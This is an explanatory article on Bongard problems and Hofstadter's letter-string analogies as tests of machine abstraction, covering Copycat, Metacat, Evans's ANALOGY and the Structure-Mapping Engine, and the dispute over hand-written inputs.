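# Bongard problems and Hofstadter's analogy puzzles as tests of machine abstraction

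## The two kinds of puzzle and why they were proposed as tests

Bongard problems and letter-string analogies are two families of puzzles that researchers in artificial intelligence and cognitive science use to study abstraction, the ability to form a general concept from a few examples. A Bongard problem consists of twelve simple drawings, six on the left and six on the right, and the solver must state the rule that separates the two sides. A letter-string analogy is a question such as "If abc changes to abd, how does ijk change in the same way?" The Russian computer scientist Mikhail Bongard published the first hundred Bongard problems in 1967. The American cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made them known in the West in 1979, and he also invented the letter-string analogies.

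People solve the easy puzzles at a glance. For decades, programs solved only some of them, and often only after a person had rewritten the puzzle in a form the program could read. Nearly every result in the field raises the question of how much of the work that person did.

### Two of Bongard's problems

In Bongard problem no. 6, every box on the left holds a triangle and every box on the right a quadrilateral. Foundalis (2006), in *Phaeaco*, a doctoral dissertation that Hofstadter supervised, counts it among the simplest of the hundred. The solver has to ignore the differences between the six triangles and find what they have in common. The rule must also exclude the right-hand boxes, so "a closed figure with straight sides" fails because it fits the quadrilaterals too. In this problem the right-hand boxes also have a description of their own, but in others they may share nothing except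 that they break the left-hand rule.

Anyone who attempts no. 6 already has the concept of a triangle, but the figures in no. 19 have no ready name. Each box holds one irregular closed outline with two wide ends joined by a thin bridge, which runs horizontally on the left and vertically on the right, according to the entry *BP19 Horizontal pinch vs. vertical pinch* in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Bongard Problems. Linhares (2000), in *A glimpse at the metaphysics of Bongard problems*, suggests imagining a phone call in which one has to describe the boxes without having solved the problem, which would be very hard. The solver must come up with the idea of a "neck" before noticing which way the necks run. Weitnauer, Goldstone and Ritter (2023), in *Perception and Simulation During Concept Learning*, treat this ability to construct new descriptions as a key part of human creativity in problem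 solving.

Bongard's book does give solvers some help in inventing the idea of a neck, though. No. 18, one page earlier, contrasts pinched shapes with unpinched ones, according to the On-Line Encyclopedia of Bongard Problems, and the *Index of Bongard Problems* lists the neck only under nos. 18, 19 and 20. Bongard often introduced an idea in one problem and then reused it in disguise, a habit that Foundalis calls priming. A person who works through the book in order reaches no. 19 with necks fresh in mind, so the puzzle is easier for them than for a program that receives it on its own.

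### What Bongard wanted from a machine

Bongard (1924–1971) earned a physics degree in Moscow in the early 1950s. In 1958 he began using computers to study pattern recognition, because he thought it was fundamental to mental processing. Between 1959 and 1961 he and his colleagues wrote two programs that learned to classify, "Arithmetic" and "Geometry". His book, *The Problem of Recognition*, was published in Moscow in 1967 and in English in 1970 as *Pattern Recognition*, with the hundred puzzles in an appendix. He died a year later on a hiking expedition in the Pamir Mountains, according to *Mikhail Moiseevich Bongard*, a short biography on Foundalis's website.

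Bongard presented the puzzles along with a plan for a program. *A System for Teaching the Classification of Geometric Patterns* (Maksimov, 1975) describes his book as a detailed analysis of why it is hard to find a classifying rule, together with the design of a system to overcome the difficulties. Maksimov, Bongard's colleague, built a version of that system. His main requirement was that the program find the same rule that people find. This is much stricter than finding any rule that works, since a great many rules will separate any given twelve pictures. He concluded that the program's vocabulary should resemble the words people use for such drawings (contour, area, slope, angle, inside), and that the program should try rules in roughly the order a person would.

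Agreement with people is a reasonable target for a theory of human perception, but it makes the correct answer depend on which people are asked. Most of Bongard's hundred problems can be solved with geometry alone. No. 100 sets various forms of the Cyrillic letter А against forms of Б, and Foundalis doubts that anyone could solve it without having seen those letters many times. No. 52 relies on arrows, and Linhares points out that it would baffle an alien that had never learned to follow one.

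Bongard also had a target in his sights. The usual way to make a machine sort images in the 1960s was to treat each picture as a point in space. Maksimov's program stored a picture as a grid of 45 by 64 cells, each black (1) or white (0), so a picture amounted to 2,880 numbers, and 2,880 numbers are the coordinates of one point in a space of 2,880 dimensions. Given labelled examples, the machine looks for a flat dividing surface, a hyperplane, with one class on each side. In practice it finds a weight *w* for every cell and a threshold *θ*, and assigns a picture to the first class whenever

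*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ > *θ*.

Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early neural network, learned its weights in this way. The method works well when each class forms a compact cloud of points. *Linear Separation and Learning* gives the familiar case of assigning each new picture to the class with the nearest average, which makes the boundary between two classes exactly a hyperplane.

Bongard objected that the classes in his puzzles do not form separate clusters in pixel space. According to Linhares, he compared them to the water and the sponge in a wet sponge, which are too thoroughly mixed for a flat cut to separate. Two drawings of the same class can differ in more pixels than two drawings of different classes. For example, shifting a vertical stroke one cell wide and twenty tall sideways by one column changes forty cells, though any person would call it the same drawing. Erasing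 two cells from the middle of the stroke changes only those two cells, but it turns an unbroken line into a broken one.

For some of the rules, one can prove that no weighted sum of the spots, compared with a threshold *θ*, separates the two sides. In no. 56, the objects within each left-hand box all have the same texture, filled or outlined, and on the right they do not. In a version with only two spots, each black (1) or white (0), the left side is "same" and the right side is "different". If the sum must exceed the threshold on the left, two white spots require 0 > *θ* and two black ones require *w*₁ + *w*₂ > *θ*. The mixed pairs on the right require *w*₁ ≤ *θ* and *w*₂ ≤ *θ*, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ 2*θ*. Since *θ* is negative, 2*θ* < *θ*, which contradicts the condition for two black spots. Swapping the sides also leads to a contradiction. *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (Minsky and Papert,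 1967), from the same year as Bongard's book, addresses the general question by classifying geometrical properties by the type of computation each one requires.

Twelve points in 2,880 dimensions are so few that some hyperplane will nearly always split them correctly, so a perceptron could get all twelve of Bongard's pictures right, but it would go wrong on a thirteenth. The objection applies only to a surface that divides pictures by their raw pixel values. A system can avoid it by first turning the pixels into more useful quantities and then dividing the pictures by those. Maksimov's program did this with hand-written operations such as filling in a contour or measuring a slope, and modern many-layered neural networks do it with learned ones.

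### One drawing at three levels

Everything therefore turns on what happens between the pixels and the rule. The same triangle can reach a solver in quite different states. As pixels, on a grid much coarser than Maksimov's, it looks like this:

```
0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0
0 0 0 1 0 1 0 0 0
0 0 1 0 0 0 1 0 0
0 1 0 0 0 0 0 1 0
1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1
```

As a list of shapes it might become

```
triangle(t1), outlined(t1), small(t1)
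```

and as a sentence, "a small outlined triangle". Each step down the page throws information away, and someone or something has to decide what to throw. If a program receives the grid and produces the list, it has inferred the representation. If a person types in the list, the representation is given, and a program that then reports "left: triangle, right: quadrilateral" for no. 6 has compared a few labels. The word that solves the puzzle was in the input.

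One could reply that this hardly matters, since a triangle is a triangle, and any competent vision module would write the same list. Linhares set out to refute exactly this reply. In no. 6 the figure is one object. In nos. 85 and 91 the solver has to see the same arrangement as three separate line segments that happen to meet, so the list ought to read

```
segment(s1), segment(s2), segment(s3)
```

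Which description of a box is right depends on the other eleven boxes. Linhares writes a description as *P*(*X*, *S*), a function of both the drawing *X* and the whole scene *S*, never of *X* alone. He therefore concludes that no separate module can describe one box in isolation and pass the result to a reasoner.

The conclusion is a little too strong, because a module could write down several alternative lists and leave the choice to the reasoner, which might be enough for triangles. Linhares's second, stronger argument is that for any finite set of shape names fixed in advance, somebody can draw a figure that falls outside it, as Bongard did in no. 19. This counts against a fixed catalogue of names, but much less against a vocabulary whose parts combine. A program could in principle build the concept "neck" when it needs it, from widths measured at successive points along a shape. But it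 cannot recover the neck from a list in which a person wrote only "closed curve", and if the person wrote "curve with a horizontal neck", then the person solved the problem. Foundalis, in *Research on the Bongard Problems*, calls input written as logical formulas "covert cheating" for this reason, and gave his own program only boxes of 100 by 100 pixels.

### Hofstadter and the alphabet

Hofstadter came across the English translation while writing *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), his widely read book on minds, mathematics and self-reference. Foundalis reports that the puzzles in the appendix of Bongard's book impressed Hofstadter more than the main text did. He gave them their own section in chapter XIX, titled "Bongard Problems", which became their usual name. He wrote that skill at solving them lies "very close to the core of 'pure' intelligence", if such a thing exists. By then he had also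 drawn 56 new ones, which relied more on abstract relations and analogy.

He also sketched a design for a solver in the book but did not build it. Linhares attributes this to the technology of the day and the size of the task. That seems plausible, because such a program must both perceive and reason, and let each process influence the other. Hofstadter wanted to keep that interaction. He and his students held that thinking cannot be modelled apart from perceiving, because understanding a situation is mostly a matter of how one sees it. Human vision was too hard to model, so their programs perceived small artificial worlds instead, which Hofstadter called microdomains.

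Earlier, in his first course on artificial intelligence, Hofstadter had asked his students and himself to write programs that could find the rule behind a sequence of numbers. The programs filled up with mathematical tricks and showed little about how people spot a pattern. He then switched to sequences built on very simple rules, so that mathematical expertise could not substitute for insight.

The alphabet is a microdomain of this kind. A solver needs to know the order of the letters and hardly anything else. Here are three rules, each of which accounts perfectly for abc becoming abd, and what each one does to other strings:

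| Rule | ijk | ppqqrrss | srqp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the last letter by its successor | ijl | ppqqrrst | srqq |
| Replace the last letter by d | ijd | ppqqrrsd | srqd |
| Replace every c by d | ijk | ppqqrrss | srqp |

For ijk, nearly everybody prefers ijl. The answer ijd contains no logical error, but few people find it satisfying because it treats d as an arbitrary letter, when d follows c just as c follows b and b follows a. As with Maksimov's program, the standard for a good answer is human judgment.

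The other two columns show that even the favourite rule gives poor answers when a solver applies it literally. Most readers see ppqqrrss as four pairs and want to change the last pair, giving ppqqrrtt. The string srqp runs backwards through the alphabet, so srqo, which replaces the last letter with its predecessor, or trqp, which replaces the first letter with its successor, seems closer to the spirit of the original change. Hofstadter called such replacements of one concept by a related one conceptual slippages. Mitchell, who wrote the letter-string program Copycat with him, describes each string in *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) as an idealised situation with objects, relations and an event. In one of her examples, axbxcx becomes abc, and the solver must do the same to pzqzrzsz, which requires seeing the x's as interruptions before answering pqrs. The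 solver is given the letters but has to work out how to group them, as in regrouping Linhares's triangle into three lines.

Microdomains have a poor reputation, and Foundalis explains why fairly. In the 1970s researchers wrote programs for tabletop worlds of simulated blocks, assuming they could add real-world detail later, but the detail turned out to be the hard part. Thomas Evans's ANALOGY program of the 1960s solved geometric puzzles from intelligence tests, but it worked from descriptions that people had prepared by hand. Foundalis replies that the world of Bongard problems is not closed in this way, and shows problems that involve motion, gravity and the third dimension. This is a good defence of Bongard problems, but a weaker one of letter-string puzzles, whose world is closed and whose letters the program doesn't have to recognise from ink. Success on those puzzles can show something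 about grouping and slippage, but not about vision.

### Stating the rule or sorting a new picture

In Bongard's original puzzles, the solver puts the rule into words, which is now called the open-ended format. In the alternative, the classification format, the solver sees the twelve drawings and a new one, and only has to say which side the new one belongs on. Bongard-LOGO, a collection of 12,000 computer-generated problems from researchers at NVIDIA, uses the classification format.

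Classification is much easier to mark, but random guessing scores 50 percent. A larger problem is that a solver can sort correctly for the wrong reason. No triangle covers more than half of the smallest upright rectangle that contains it, while many quadrilaterals do. A program that measured only this ratio would sort many new pictures for no. 6 correctly without detecting corners or sides. Maksimov saw a similar weakness in Evans's puzzles, which offered five possible answers. When the options are fixed, a solver can use any rule that picks out one of them, so the puzzle doesn't test which rule a person would think of first.

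A solver is unlikely to state the right rule by luck, but someone has to judge the wording. In Bongard problem no. 63, each object has one thickened edge, which is on the right in the left-hand boxes and on the left in the right-hand boxes. Bongard describes the difference as shading. Foundalis notes that "thicker on the right" is equally correct as geometry, and a person may well report that the light comes from the left. A strict marker accepts only one of these answers and a lenient one accepts all three, so two studies can give the same solver different scores.

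Letter-string puzzles fall between the formats, because the solver produces an answer freely but does not state the rule behind it. The answer ijl, for example, could come from "replace the last letter by its successor" or from "replace the last letter by l". To find out which rule the solver used, a tester has to change the target string and ask again.

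## Copycat, a program for letter-string analogies

Copycat, the program Hofstadter designed for his own puzzles, displays each answer along with the rule behind it, the groups of letters the program formed and the matches it made between the strings. Hofstadter (1984) proposed the program in *The Copycat Project*, a memo for MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, and Melanie Mitchell then wrote it as her doctoral project. Her book *Analogy-Making as Perception* (1993) describes it in full.

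Hofstadter and Mitchell used letter puzzles to build a working model of how people adapt a concept to fit a new situation. The program is named after its task, in which the solver has to be a copycat and do "the same thing" to one string that was done to another. The difficulty is deciding what counts as "the same".

### What the program starts with

Before a run, a person gives Copycat three strings, such as abc, abd and xyz, and specifies that abc changes to abd and that xyz is the string to change. The program starts with each letter's type (such as c), its neighbours in the string, and whether it is at either end. The input does not label abc as an alphabetical sequence or jjj as a unit.

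The program's permanent knowledge consists of about sixty concepts, which its designers picked. *The Copycat Project*, a book chapter by Hofstadter and Mitchell (1995), lists most of them. They include the 26 letters, successor and predecessor, the first and last places in the alphabet, left and right, leftmost and rightmost, letter and group, group length, the numbers 1 to 3, sameness, and opposite. The program also has the order of the alphabet, but only as steps between adjacent letters. It can go from t to u, but it cannot work out that t comes eleven letters after i.

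In Copycat, the alphabet is linear, so z has no successor. Many people change xyz to xya, but the designers deliberately barred this answer so that the program would have to reconsider the string when it got stuck at z. They also left out the shapes and sounds of letters, the words that letters might spell, and the human habits of reading from the left and reciting the alphabet forwards. Hofstadter and Mitchell count the lack of these habits as a strength, because the habits concern letters rather than thinking in general.

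Copycat's input is symbolic, but it contains less of the answer than the typed-in list of shapes for Bongard's triangle, which already included the word that solves the puzzle. For iijjkk, Copycat receives six labelled letters and has to form the three pairs itself. It also has to choose which descriptions matter, match the parts of one string to the parts of another, and drop a reading that fails. It does none of the work that comes before the letters, such as finding marks on a page and telling an i from a j, and it never has to decide which two situations are worth comparing.

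### Concepts, structures, agents and temperature

The Slipnet is the program's long-term memory, a network with one node for each concept. Links join related nodes, and the length of a link represents the distance between their concepts. The shorter the link, the more readily one concept slips into the other. Each node also has a level of activation, which rises when the program finds an instance of the concept in the strings, spreads to neighbouring nodes, and fades unless new instances renew it.

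Link lengths change during a run. Links carry labels that are themselves concepts in the network. The links between left and right, successor and predecessor, and first and last all carry the label "opposite", so they all shrink when the node "opposite" becomes active. One slippage between opposites therefore makes the others easier, which lets the program reverse its whole reading of a string instead of just one part. In the puzzle with ijk, nothing activates "opposite", so successor and predecessor stay far apart. The network returns to its original state before the next run.

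Hofstadter and Mitchell also gave each concept a fixed number for its "conceptual depth", roughly how far it is from anything directly visible in the string. The letter a is shallow, "successor" is deeper, and "opposite" is deeper still. Deep concepts lose activation slowly, strengthen the structures that use them, and are less likely to slip.

The Workspace is Copycat's short-term memory. It starts with only the letters, and the program adds structures: bonds between neighbouring letters, groups of bonded letters, and bridges from an object in one string to its counterpart in another. The program also writes a rule for the change from abc to abd by filling the blanks in "Replace ___ by ___", because it assumes that exactly one letter changed. It usually chooses an abstract description such as "rightmost letter" over a literal one such as "c". Contradictory structures cannot coexist. For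 example, abc can be a group that ascends to the right or descends to the left, but not both. To replace an existing structure, a conflicting new one must beat it in a contest, which the stronger structure usually wins.

Small pieces of code called codelets do all of this work, and no central routine directs them. One codelet might compare two neighbouring letters, and another might estimate how well a proposed bond fits the bonds around it. If the estimate is good, a third builds the bond. Waiting codelets are held in a pool called the Coderack. Each has an urgency value, and the program picks the next one at random, with more urgent codelets more likely to be chosen. Some codelets search for anything of interest. Others come from active nodes in the Slipnet and search for one thing, so a successor bond in abc soon leads to a search for successor bonds in xyz.

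Copycat chooses each codelet by a lottery weighted by urgency, rather than always running the most urgent one. Suppose a hundred codelets of urgency 1 support one reading of a string, and two codelets of urgency 20 support another. The hundred have a total urgency of 100 and the pair 40, so the lottery picks one of the hundred on about 71 percent of first draws. If Copycat always ran the most urgent codelet, the pair would go first, and if each of them posted an urgent follow-up, the hundred might never run. With the lottery, the program can run quick, shallow checks on many readings at once and keep the longer checks for the few that have passed the quick ones.

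Temperature, a number from 0 to 100, measures how little order the Workspace contains. It starts at 100, falls as the program builds strong structures that fit together, and rises when structures break. It also controls how random each choice is. If one letter has twice the claim on attention that another has, a codelet at a middling temperature picks it twice as often. At a high temperature the codelet picks the two almost equally, and at a low one it nearly always picks the stronger. A simple formula with this behaviour gives an option of weight *s*₁, against a rival of weight *s*₂, the probability

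*s*₁ᵏ / (*s*₁ᵏ + *s*₂ᵏ),

where the exponent *k* grows as the temperature falls. For weights of 2 and 1, *k* = 1 gives 67 percent, *k* near 0 gives about 50 percent, and *k* = 4 gives 94 percent.

Simulated annealing, an older optimisation technique, also uses a temperature, but lowers it on a fixed schedule. Copycat's temperature depends on how well the current reading holds together, so it can rise again after a failure. In their 1989 conference paper *The Role of Computational Temperature in a Computer Model of Concepts*, Mitchell and Hofstadter defend this policy by comparing it to gambling on two slot machines with unknown payoffs. The best strategy is to keep trying both while shifting faster and faster towards the one that seems better. The comparison supports becoming less random as evidence comes in, but not Copycat's particular measure of evidence, because the gambler receives actual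 payoffs while Copycat scores structures it built itself.

The designers had been using temperature for a long time before they realised that its final value could also be used to grade the answer. A low final temperature means that many strong, mutually consistent structures support the answer.

### From the successor of z to wyz

The 1989 paper shows the screens from one run on the puzzle "abc changes to abd; what does xyz change to?" Codelets first tie the a and b of abc to the a and b of abd. A bridge forms between c and z, because each is at the right end of its string, and the temperature drops to 76. When a codelet proposes a predecessor bond between z and y, the proposal fails because the change from c to d has activated the successor node, and a successor bond replaces it.

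By now the temperature is 71. The program groups abc as a run of letters ascending from left to right, writes the rule "replace the rightmost letter by its successor", and groups xyz in the same way. It connects a to x, b to y and c to z, so every letter is matched with one that has exactly the same role, and the temperature falls almost to zero. The program then tries to apply the rule to xyz, but z has no successor.

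The temperature jumps back to 100, so weak structures can now replace strong ones. The bridge between a and x breaks. Because z caused the failure, the z node becomes highly active and passes activation to "last in the alphabet", which passes some on to "first in the alphabet". After several failed attempts, a codelet proposes a bridge between a and z. This bridge needs two slippages, from leftmost to rightmost and from first to last. On most runs the program never builds this bridge or soon destroys it, but in this run the program keeps it.

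The bridge between a and z leads Copycat to match abc, read from left to right, with xyz, read from right to left, so that the letters of xyz descend through the alphabet. The bond between y and z reverses, and then the one between x and y. The temperature falls to 60 and keeps falling as c pairs with x. The slippages change "rightmost" to "leftmost" and "successor" to "predecessor" in the rule. The new rule, "replace the leftmost letter by its predecessor", turns x into w and gives wyz.

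The two slippages in the rule belong together here, though not in every puzzle. Applying them separately and together to xyz and to kji gives these answers:

| Change to the rule | kji | xyz |
|---|---|---|
| None | kjj | no answer |
| Rightmost becomes leftmost | lji | yyz |
| Successor becomes predecessor | kjh | xyy |
| Both | jji | wyz |

Like abc, xyz goes up the alphabet from left to right and down from right to left. A consistent match with abc therefore needs either no slippage, which leads to the dead end, or both slippages, which lead to wyz. The string kji goes down from left to right and up from right to left, so a consistent match needs exactly one slippage and gives kjh or lji. The other entries mix two ways of reading the same string. The answer yyz, for instance, changes the leftmost letter, as wyz does, but still moves it up the alphabet. Copycat's designers did not build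 this table into the program. A consistent reading has to emerge from many small competitions between structures, and the program sometimes fails to reach one.

### How often each answer comes up

Copycat makes random choices, so a single run shows only what it can do, not what it usually does. Hofstadter and Mitchell (1988) make this point about the runs they print in *Conceptual Slippage and Analogy-Making*. At that stage, the program almost always changed pqrs to pqrt and rarely to pqrd. For ssrrqqpp, it often gave ssrrqqoo or ttrrqqpp, which both treat the pairs as units, and rarely gave the rigid ssrrqqpq or ssrrqqpd.

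Mitchell and Hofstadter (1990), in *The Right Concept at the Right Time*, ran the program about 650 times on a harder puzzle: abc changes to abd; what does mrrjjj change to? Most people replace the j's by k's and answer mrrkkk. That answer ignores the fact that abc is an alphabetical run, and no such run appears among m, r and j. The lengths of the groups do form a sequence, though: 1, 2, 3. If the last length goes up by one, the answer is mrrjjjj, which many people find more satisfying once they think of it. The program produced nine different answers. Here they are from the most to the least frequent, with the average final temperature for each:

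| Answer | What changed | Final temperature |
|---|---|---|
| mrrkkk | last group to its successor | 42 |
| mrrjjk | last letter to its successor | 52 |
| mrrjjjj | length of the last group to its successor | 14 |
| mrrjkk | last two j's, taken as a group | 49 |
| nrrjjj | first letter to its successor | 40 |
| mrrjjd | last letter to d | 56 |
| mrrjjj | nothing, because the rule was "replace c by d" | 65 |
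| mrrddd | last group to d | 54 |
| drrjjj | first letter to d | 56 |

The most frequent answer, mrrkkk, came up in 291 runs. The answer mrrjjjj had by far the lowest temperature but was only the third most frequent. Mitchell and Hofstadter conclude that obviousness and elegance are independent.

Reaching mrrjjjj depends on luck as well as pressure. In the published run, the program attaches the length 2 to the group rr after 225 codelets, but the concept of length then fades because nothing else uses it. Meanwhile, rr and jjj are both sameness groups, and the lone m belongs to no group. Together, these facts make it just plausible to treat m as a group with one member, which the program normally avoids. Once that group exists, the program notices its unusual length and finds the step from 1 to 2, and the temperature falls to 36. The concept of length then stays active long enough for the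 program to find the 3.

The temperatures are not a perfect guide to good answers. Mitchell and Hofstadter call nrrjjj one of the "downright bizarre" results, but its average temperature of 40 is slightly better than the 42 of mrrkkk, the answer most people give. The program's random choices seldom lead to nrrjjj, however.

*Competing Models of Analogy* (Burns and Holyoak, 1994) compares Copycat's results on two other puzzles with the answers of people whom Burns and a colleague had tested. Copycat's results come from Mitchell's runs, which numbered more than a thousand for kji. The table below adds what Hofstadter and Mitchell report about people's responses to pqrs and mrrjjj.

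| String to change | Copycat's commonest answers | People's commonest answers |
|---|---|---|
| pqrs | pqrt | pqrt |
| kji | kjh, kjj, lji | kjh, kjj, lji |
| xyz, with xya barred | xyd, then wyz | wyz |
| mrrjjj | mrrkkk, then mrrjjk | mrrkkk |

Copycat's agreement with the college students on kji is impressive, since both have the same three leading answers. But on xyz, the puzzle that best shows the program's flexibility, it does worse than people. Its usual answer, xyd, comes from the rule "replace the rightmost letter by d", which avoids the problem at z without reinterpreting the string. People who are not allowed to answer xya most often give wyz.

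The rank of wyz among Copycat's answers also changed as the program developed. In 1989 Mitchell and Hofstadter wrote that wyz was rare and that xyd, xyz and yyz were all more common. In the 1993 results, wyz was the second most common answer. The puzzle was the same, so the frequencies depend partly on settings that the designers adjusted.

People also give answers that Copycat has not produced in any reported run. Some change kji to kjl, and some change xyz to zyw, which reverses the string and changes a letter. Copycat cannot reverse a string because its rules can only replace one thing with another. Burns and Holyoak obtained both answers from a rival program, ACME, and argued that Copycat is less flexible than ACME in some respects.

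Readers can still run Copycat using fargonauts' *copycat*, a Python version that comes with sample output for ten runs on ppqqrr. Six runs gave ppqqss, at an average final temperature of 23.4, and four gave the more literal ppqqrs, at 37.3. Ten runs of a rewritten program are weak evidence about the original, but they show the same pattern, in which the program rates the fluid answer as better and still gives the literal one fairly often.

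Mitchell and Hofstadter reply that nobody should compare the frequencies strictly with people's, because Copycat doesn't model people's particular habits with letter strings. They care more that the program can reach strange answers but nearly always avoids them. Hofstadter later added that averaging over many people would wipe out the insight of any one of them, which is what he wanted to model. This is reasonable for rare, creative answers, but it makes the model hard to test. If a mismatch in the common answers doesn't count against it, a match, as with kji, shouldn't count for much in its favour.

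### Objections and replies

Hofstadter and Mitchell answer the most obvious complaint, that the program's world is tiny, by saying they meant its parts to stand for other things. "Successor" is an idealised version of relations such as "parent of", "friend of" or "employed by", and a run like abc stands for a family or a workplace. They compare the alphabet to the frictionless surfaces of physics, which let physicists study one effect in isolation.

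The comparison with a physicist's frictionless surface holds for slippage, which the letter strings isolate very well, but it is weaker for relations. Each letter except z has exactly one undisputed successor, whereas a person can have many friends, and observers can disagree about who they are. Copycat therefore has to work out only whether a relation matters, not whether it holds. A physicist can also add friction back into the equations and check the result against a real surface. The corresponding check for Copycat would be to test a program with the same architecture in a messier domain.

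A more serious worry is the choice of concepts. The program has sixty, all relevant to some letter-string puzzle, so it has far fewer chances to go wrong than a person, who might think of anything. Hofstadter and Mitchell also assigned high depth values to concepts that, in their experience, kept coming up in many kinds of situation and lay behind the best insights. For example, the route to wyz depends on the concept "first in the alphabet", which they gave a greater depth than "successor". The program therefore starts each run with some of its designers' judgment about what makes a good analogy.

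The designers can fairly reply that this does not amount to supplying the solution, because the same network, with the same numbers, serves every puzzle. They did not prepare a special description of xyz, and the program has to discover during the run that "first" and "last" are relevant. Researchers have long disputed whether the same defence applies to other analogy programs of the period, in a debate that began with the Structure-Mapping Engine. The defence does not cover Copycat's tuning, and Mitchell herself wrote in 2021 that the architecture and its parameters were complicated and somewhat ad hoc.

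Copycat also learns nothing. It carries no changes over from one run to the next, and it cannot add to its list of sixty concepts. Hofstadter and Mitchell concede in their chapter that it does not learn "in the usual sense", but maintain that the project does concern learning if the word includes adapting concepts to new contexts. That broadens the word a good deal. Changing "successor" into "predecessor" for one puzzle is very different from acquiring the idea of a "neck" while looking at the outlines in Bongard problem no. 19, and Copycat does nothing like the second. Mitchell writes in a later review that the program adapts concepts it already has and does not form new ones.

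### The related programs

Copycat belonged to a family of programs from Hofstadter's research group. An earlier one, Seek-Whence, which Meredith completed in 1986, worked on simple number sequences, where the difficulty is finding the right way to divide the numbers into groups. Hofstadter had turned to these sequences after setting a harder mixture for his first class on artificial intelligence. *Programming Paradigms*, a magazine column from 1995, reprints some of that mixture. One sequence begins 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4 and is easy to continue. Another begins 2, 1, 2, 1, 1, 4, 1, 1, 6, 1, 1 and comes from the continued fraction for the mathematical constant *e*, which writes the number as a chain of fractions. Tabletop, by Robert French, applied the architecture to a coffeehouse table, where the program has to find the object on one side that corresponds to an object on the other.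 Position and kind of object can suggest different answers, so a cup might correspond to another cup or to whatever stands in the same place. Letter Spirit, with Gary McGraw, dealt with the shapes of letters, which Copycat ignores. Given one or a few letters of an invented typeface on a coarse grid, the program was meant to design the rest of the alphabet in the same style.

James Marshall's *Metacat* (1999) extends Copycat, which cannot explain why one analogy is better than another and keeps no memory of what it has done. When Copycat fails because z has no successor, it can return to the same reading of the puzzle and fail again. Metacat records the main events of its own run, so it can detect such a loop and search in another direction. It also stores past answers, compares them, and prints comments on them in English. Given a puzzle and an answer, it can work backwards to a rule that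 would justify the answer, which lets it evaluate solutions it didn't find. Marshall's *Metacat Home Page* still offers the source code, in a version from 2016. His dissertation reports that for some puzzles, such as eeqee changing to qeeq, the program writes rules so convoluted that no person would think of them.

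## The Structure-Mapping Engine and the dispute over hand-written descriptions

Copycat works only with the alphabet. Other researchers wanted programs that could draw analogies on any subject, but a person had to give them a description of each subject.

Thomas Evans had already faced this problem in the 1960s with ANALOGY, a program he wrote to answer a standard intelligence-test question: figure A is to figure B as figure C is to which of five other figures? He published an account of it in 1968, which the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus quoted in his critique of artificial intelligence, *What Computers Can't Do* (1972).

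ANALOGY needed a person to convert each drawing into a list of dots and curves, giving the coordinates of the points where a line started, bent or ended, and the curvature of each stretch between them. The program's first part then split the figure into separate objects, worked out which lay inside, above or to the left of which, and checked whether rotating, reflecting or rescaling one object would turn it into another. Its second part wrote rules for turning A into B, loosened them until they also turned C into one of the answers, and chose the answer whose rule needed the least loosening.

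For a small triangle inside a large square, the person's list held the positions of seven corners but not the words "triangle" or "inside". This gave the program far less help than the typed-in list of shapes for Bongard problem no. 6. But the person still found the lines on the page and decided where each one ended, and Evans had chosen the small set of relations that the program could compute.

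### Matching the solar system to the atom

*The Structure-Mapping Engine* (Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner, 1989) describes a program, SME, that receives two situations already described as lists of logical statements and finds the best way to line them up. It implements a theory that the psychologist Dedre Gentner set out in *Structure-Mapping* (1983). In that theory, people see a situation as a set of objects with attributes (the sun is yellow) and relations between them (the sun attracts the planet). An analogy carries relations across and drops attributes that play no part in them, so an analogy between the solar system and an atom keeps the attraction and drops the color.

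One of their examples is the old comparison between the solar system and Ernest Rutherford's model of the hydrogen atom. A person gave SME these two descriptions, shown here in a tidied notation:

```
Solar system
  CAUSE( GRAVITY(MASS(sun), MASS(planet)),
         ATTRACTS(sun, planet) )
  CAUSE( AND( GREATER(MASS(sun), MASS(planet)),
              ATTRACTS(sun, planet) ),
         REVOLVE(planet, sun) )
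  GREATER( TEMPERATURE(sun), TEMPERATURE(planet) )

Atom
  CAUSE( OPPOSITE-SIGN(CHARGE(nucleus), CHARGE(electron)),
         ATTRACTS(nucleus, electron) )
  GREATER( MASS(nucleus), MASS(electron) )
  REVOLVE(electron, nucleus)
```

In the solar system's description, the planet revolves around the sun because the sun is heavier and attracts it. The atom's description also includes a mass difference, an attraction and a revolution, but no cause for the revolution.

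SME begins by pairing individual statements. Two relations can match only if they have the same name, so ATTRACTS goes with ATTRACTS and REVOLVE with REVOLVE. Functions such as MASS and TEMPERATURE stand for quantities, and SME can match different functions when the relations containing them match. The atom's one GREATER statement can therefore go with either the sun's greater mass or its higher temperature. Matching two statements also means matching their parts, so if ATTRACTS(sun, planet) goes with ATTRACTS(nucleus, electron), the sun has to go with the nucleus and the planet with the electron. SME drops any match whose parts fail to match, so it drops the match between the CAUSE statements because GRAVITY and OPPOSITE-SIGN have different names.

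It then merges the surviving pairs into the largest sets that contain no contradiction. No item may have two partners, so the mass comparison and the temperature comparison go into competing mappings. The attraction and the revolution join the mass comparison because all three fall under the same CAUSE relation in the solar system, while the temperatures are not connected to anything else.

Once it has a mapping, SME looks for statements about the solar system that build on the matched facts but have no counterpart in the atom. It copies them over with the names changed, and so proposes that the difference in mass and the attraction together cause the electron to revolve around the nucleus. This is the standard reading of the analogy. But SME does not check what it copies. By the published rules, it should also copy the other CAUSE statement, which would make gravity the reason the nucleus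 attracts the electron, although the atom's description already attributes that attraction to opposite charges. Falkenhainer and colleagues treat all such inferences as guesses for other programs to test.

In the last step, SME scores each mapping. In the simplest version of the scoring rules, a pair of statements with the same name gets 0.5 points of evidence and passes 80 percent of its evidence to the pairs directly beneath it. Two pieces of evidence *a* and *b* combine to 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), so an isolated match has 0.5, but one beneath another matched statement has 1 − (1 − 0.5)(1 − 0.4) = 0.7. SME adds up the evidence in each mapping, so deep, connected systems of relations score higher than loose facts, a preference Gentner calls systematicity. The standard reading scored 6.03, the one that matched temperature to mass scored 4.04, and a muddled one that paired the sun's mass with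 the electron's scored 1.87.

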